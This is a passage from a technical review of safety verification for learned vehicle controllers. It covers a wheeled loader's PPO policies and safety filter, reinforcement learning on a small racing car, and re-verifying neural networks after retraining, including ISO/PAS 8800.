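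Estimating a model from data also enlarges the reachable sets. In an example from the same paper, the reachable set after four steps had an area of 15.6 with the true model, 255.5 with a basic data-driven method and 148.1 with the paper's improved method.

It is often hard to collect enough independent recordings of a real vehicle. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which includes a maritime case study, therefore measures real disturbances, adds them to a simulator and generates as many runs as the analysis needs. Extra simulated runs make the result more precise for the simulator, but they add no information about real wind or waves.

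### A 23-tonne wheeled loader

Roullier and colleagues used a measured bound on a full-size loader whose front and rear bodies pivot about a joint. The loader carries only a GPS receiver, a steering-angle sensor and an inertial sensor, none of which detects the engaged gear. They therefore trained a neural network on recordings from the machine to predict its speed and steering, and used that network as a simulator.

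Two policies were trained in the simulator with PPO. One converts a desired speed into engine and brake commands 100 times a second. The other tracks the path. Four times a second, it compares the loader's state with the next 15 points of the planned trajectory, which cover 3.75 s of driving, and sets a speed and a steering angle. Its reward penalises jerky commands and the position and heading errors of both bodies. Neither policy was trained further on the real machine.

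| Test | Loader | Safety filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a changing speed command | Physical | None | 1.3 s delay, against 3.8 s with a conventional controller |
| Compare path-tracking controllers on ten paths | Simulated | None | Learned policy gave the best trade-off between speed and largest deviation |
| Drive three paths on a work site | Physical | None | Largest deviations 0.87 m, 1.54 m and 1.91 m |
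| Compare three filters among obstacles | Simulated | All three | Two filters got the loader past every obstacle |
| Drive a work cycle through narrow corridors | Physical | Best of the three | Sides stayed about 0.5 m or more from the walls |

The loader reversed and then drove forward on each of the three paths. The first path, from a parking area to a stockpile, had continuous curvature. The second, from a hopper to a parking area, had sloping ground where the loader changed direction. The speed policy drove the loader slightly faster than commanded there, and the loader's inertia carried it 1.54 m off the path.

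The loader drove the third path, from a stockpile to the hopper, immediately after the first. It began with a very different curvature, and the steering could not change instantly to match, so the loader strayed 1.91 m from the path before returning. A wider model could include disturbances like the slope, but the jump in curvature is a planning fault, since no controller could have followed that path exactly.

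The safety filter predicts the loader's motion with a simpler model that assumes flat ground. It changes the policy's planned commands when necessary to keep both bodies clear of obstacles. Every plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop in time. At a steady 2 m/s, the filter must therefore reserve about 3.3 m for stopping, plus room for the bodies to swing as the steering moves. If the filter finds no new plan, the loader follows the rest of the previous one and stops.

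Roullier and colleagues use this final condition, which the filter of Zhou and colleagues lacks, to prove that a loader that starts safely stays safe. The proof holds as long as the model's error stays below a margin μ. They set μ to the largest distance between predicted and measured positions in their recordings, so the error could exceed μ on a slope steeper than any in the recordings.

In the simulated comparison, when a filter corrected only the next command, the loader lurched back and forth in front of the first obstacle and never got past it. When a filter corrected the whole plan, the loader got round the obstacles but averaged 3.60 m from its scheduled position. The chosen filter also penalises distance from the positions the policy had planned, which reduced the average to 1.49 m.

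For the corridor test, Roullier and colleagues deliberately placed the path 0.75 m from a wall, too close for the 3 m wide loader to follow without a collision. The filter kept the antenna, at the middle of the machine, at least 2.04 m from the walls, so it moved the loader about 1.3 m or more off its path. The filter enforces clearance from obstacles but doesn't bound the cross-track error.

The filter's commands came every 0.28 s on average instead of every 0.25 s, with one gap of 0.59 s as the loader slowly approached its final position. At 2 m/s, the loader would have covered 1.2 m in that time. The corridor test was also a single drive, and one drive without a collision rules out only collision rates above 95%.

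### Training on the physical car

Training on the vehicle itself avoids a simulator's errors. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained each policy on a one-tenth-scale racing car, using one battery charge of 20 to 33 minutes. The policy added a limited correction to a conventional controller's steering and speed commands. Whenever the car left the track or pointed too far from the racing line, the conventional controller took over and brought it back.

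They trained three policies for each combination of track and tyres, then drove each one until it had completed 20 clean laps. The last column gives the total number of times the three policies left the track.

| Track | Tyre friction | Mean lap, conventional (s) | Mean lap, learned (s) | Times off track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.01 | 10.50 | 9.56 | 2 |
| C | 0.75 | 13.45 | 12.50 | 1 |
| Y | 1.01 | 8.62 | 7.97 | 6 |

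The learned policies were 7% to 9% faster, but the conventional controller never left the track. Most of the learned policies' departures were slight cuts across a corner.

A policy trained on the physical car still depends on its training conditions. Hildisch and colleagues tested the three policies from track C on track Y without retraining. One beat the conventional controller after a single collision, while the other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the runs. After training on track Y for another battery charge, the three policies left the track four times in total. The researchers trained new policies for the slippery tyres, so the results don't show how a policy performs when the grip changes. The control rate also rose from 10 commands a second in training to 15 in use.

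This approach gives test results but no proof, because reachable sets and Lyapunov functions need a model. The recordings from training could help build one. They come from many versions of the policy, good and bad, so they probably cover more of the car's behaviour than recordings of a finished controller would.

### What survives retraining

A certificate for a neural network applies to one set of weights. Retraining changes the weights, and even a small update can change the network's command in some state enough to invalidate the proof. The simplest remedy is to run the verifier again, as Kresse and colleagues do after each repair and as *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proposes doing after each round of training.

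*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses parts of the old proof to verify the retrained network. The old proof contains a range for the output of every unit in each layer. The verifier checks, one layer at a time, that inputs within the old ranges still produce outputs within the next layer's old ranges. If every layer passes, the final output is still safe. If one layer fails, the verifier widens that layer's ranges and checks whether a later layer brings the values back inside its old ranges. In the worst case, the verifier can reuse nothing and has to start from scratch.

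They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera. Over four successive rounds of fine-tuning, checking the network again took between 4% and 38% of the time of the original check, with the layers split into parts that ran in parallel. Two later papers extend the idea. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the way the old proof divided the problem into cases, and *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) uses the stored ranges during retraining so that the new network is likely to keep the old one's verified properties.

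The check by Cheng and Yan covers only the network's output, not the closed loop, but it could still be useful for a path tracker. A reachability proof often represents the policy only by a range of commands for each set of states. If the retrained policy's commands stay within those ranges, the old reachable sets remain valid.

Other evidence depends less on the weights. The analysis of a supervisor and its fallback controller still applies. The test routes and the vehicle model can be reused, but the new policy has to drive the routes again, and the measured bound on the model's error may no longer hold. If the new policy drives faster or turns harder than the one in the recordings, the model's error can be larger than those recordings showed.

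The engineer can retrain the loader's path-tracking policy freely, because the filter's proof makes no assumptions about it. If the speed policy changes, though, the engineer has to fit the filter's model again and measure a new μ, because that model describes the loader together with its speed policy.

For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses such changes. It has a clause titled "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment", which implies that a retrained system needs new validation and approval before it returns to the road. Another clause covers periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), the document also requires developers to assess how differences between the development environment and the one in the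 vehicle could affect safety. ISO limits the document to series-production road vehicles, so it doesn't cover a sidewalk robot.
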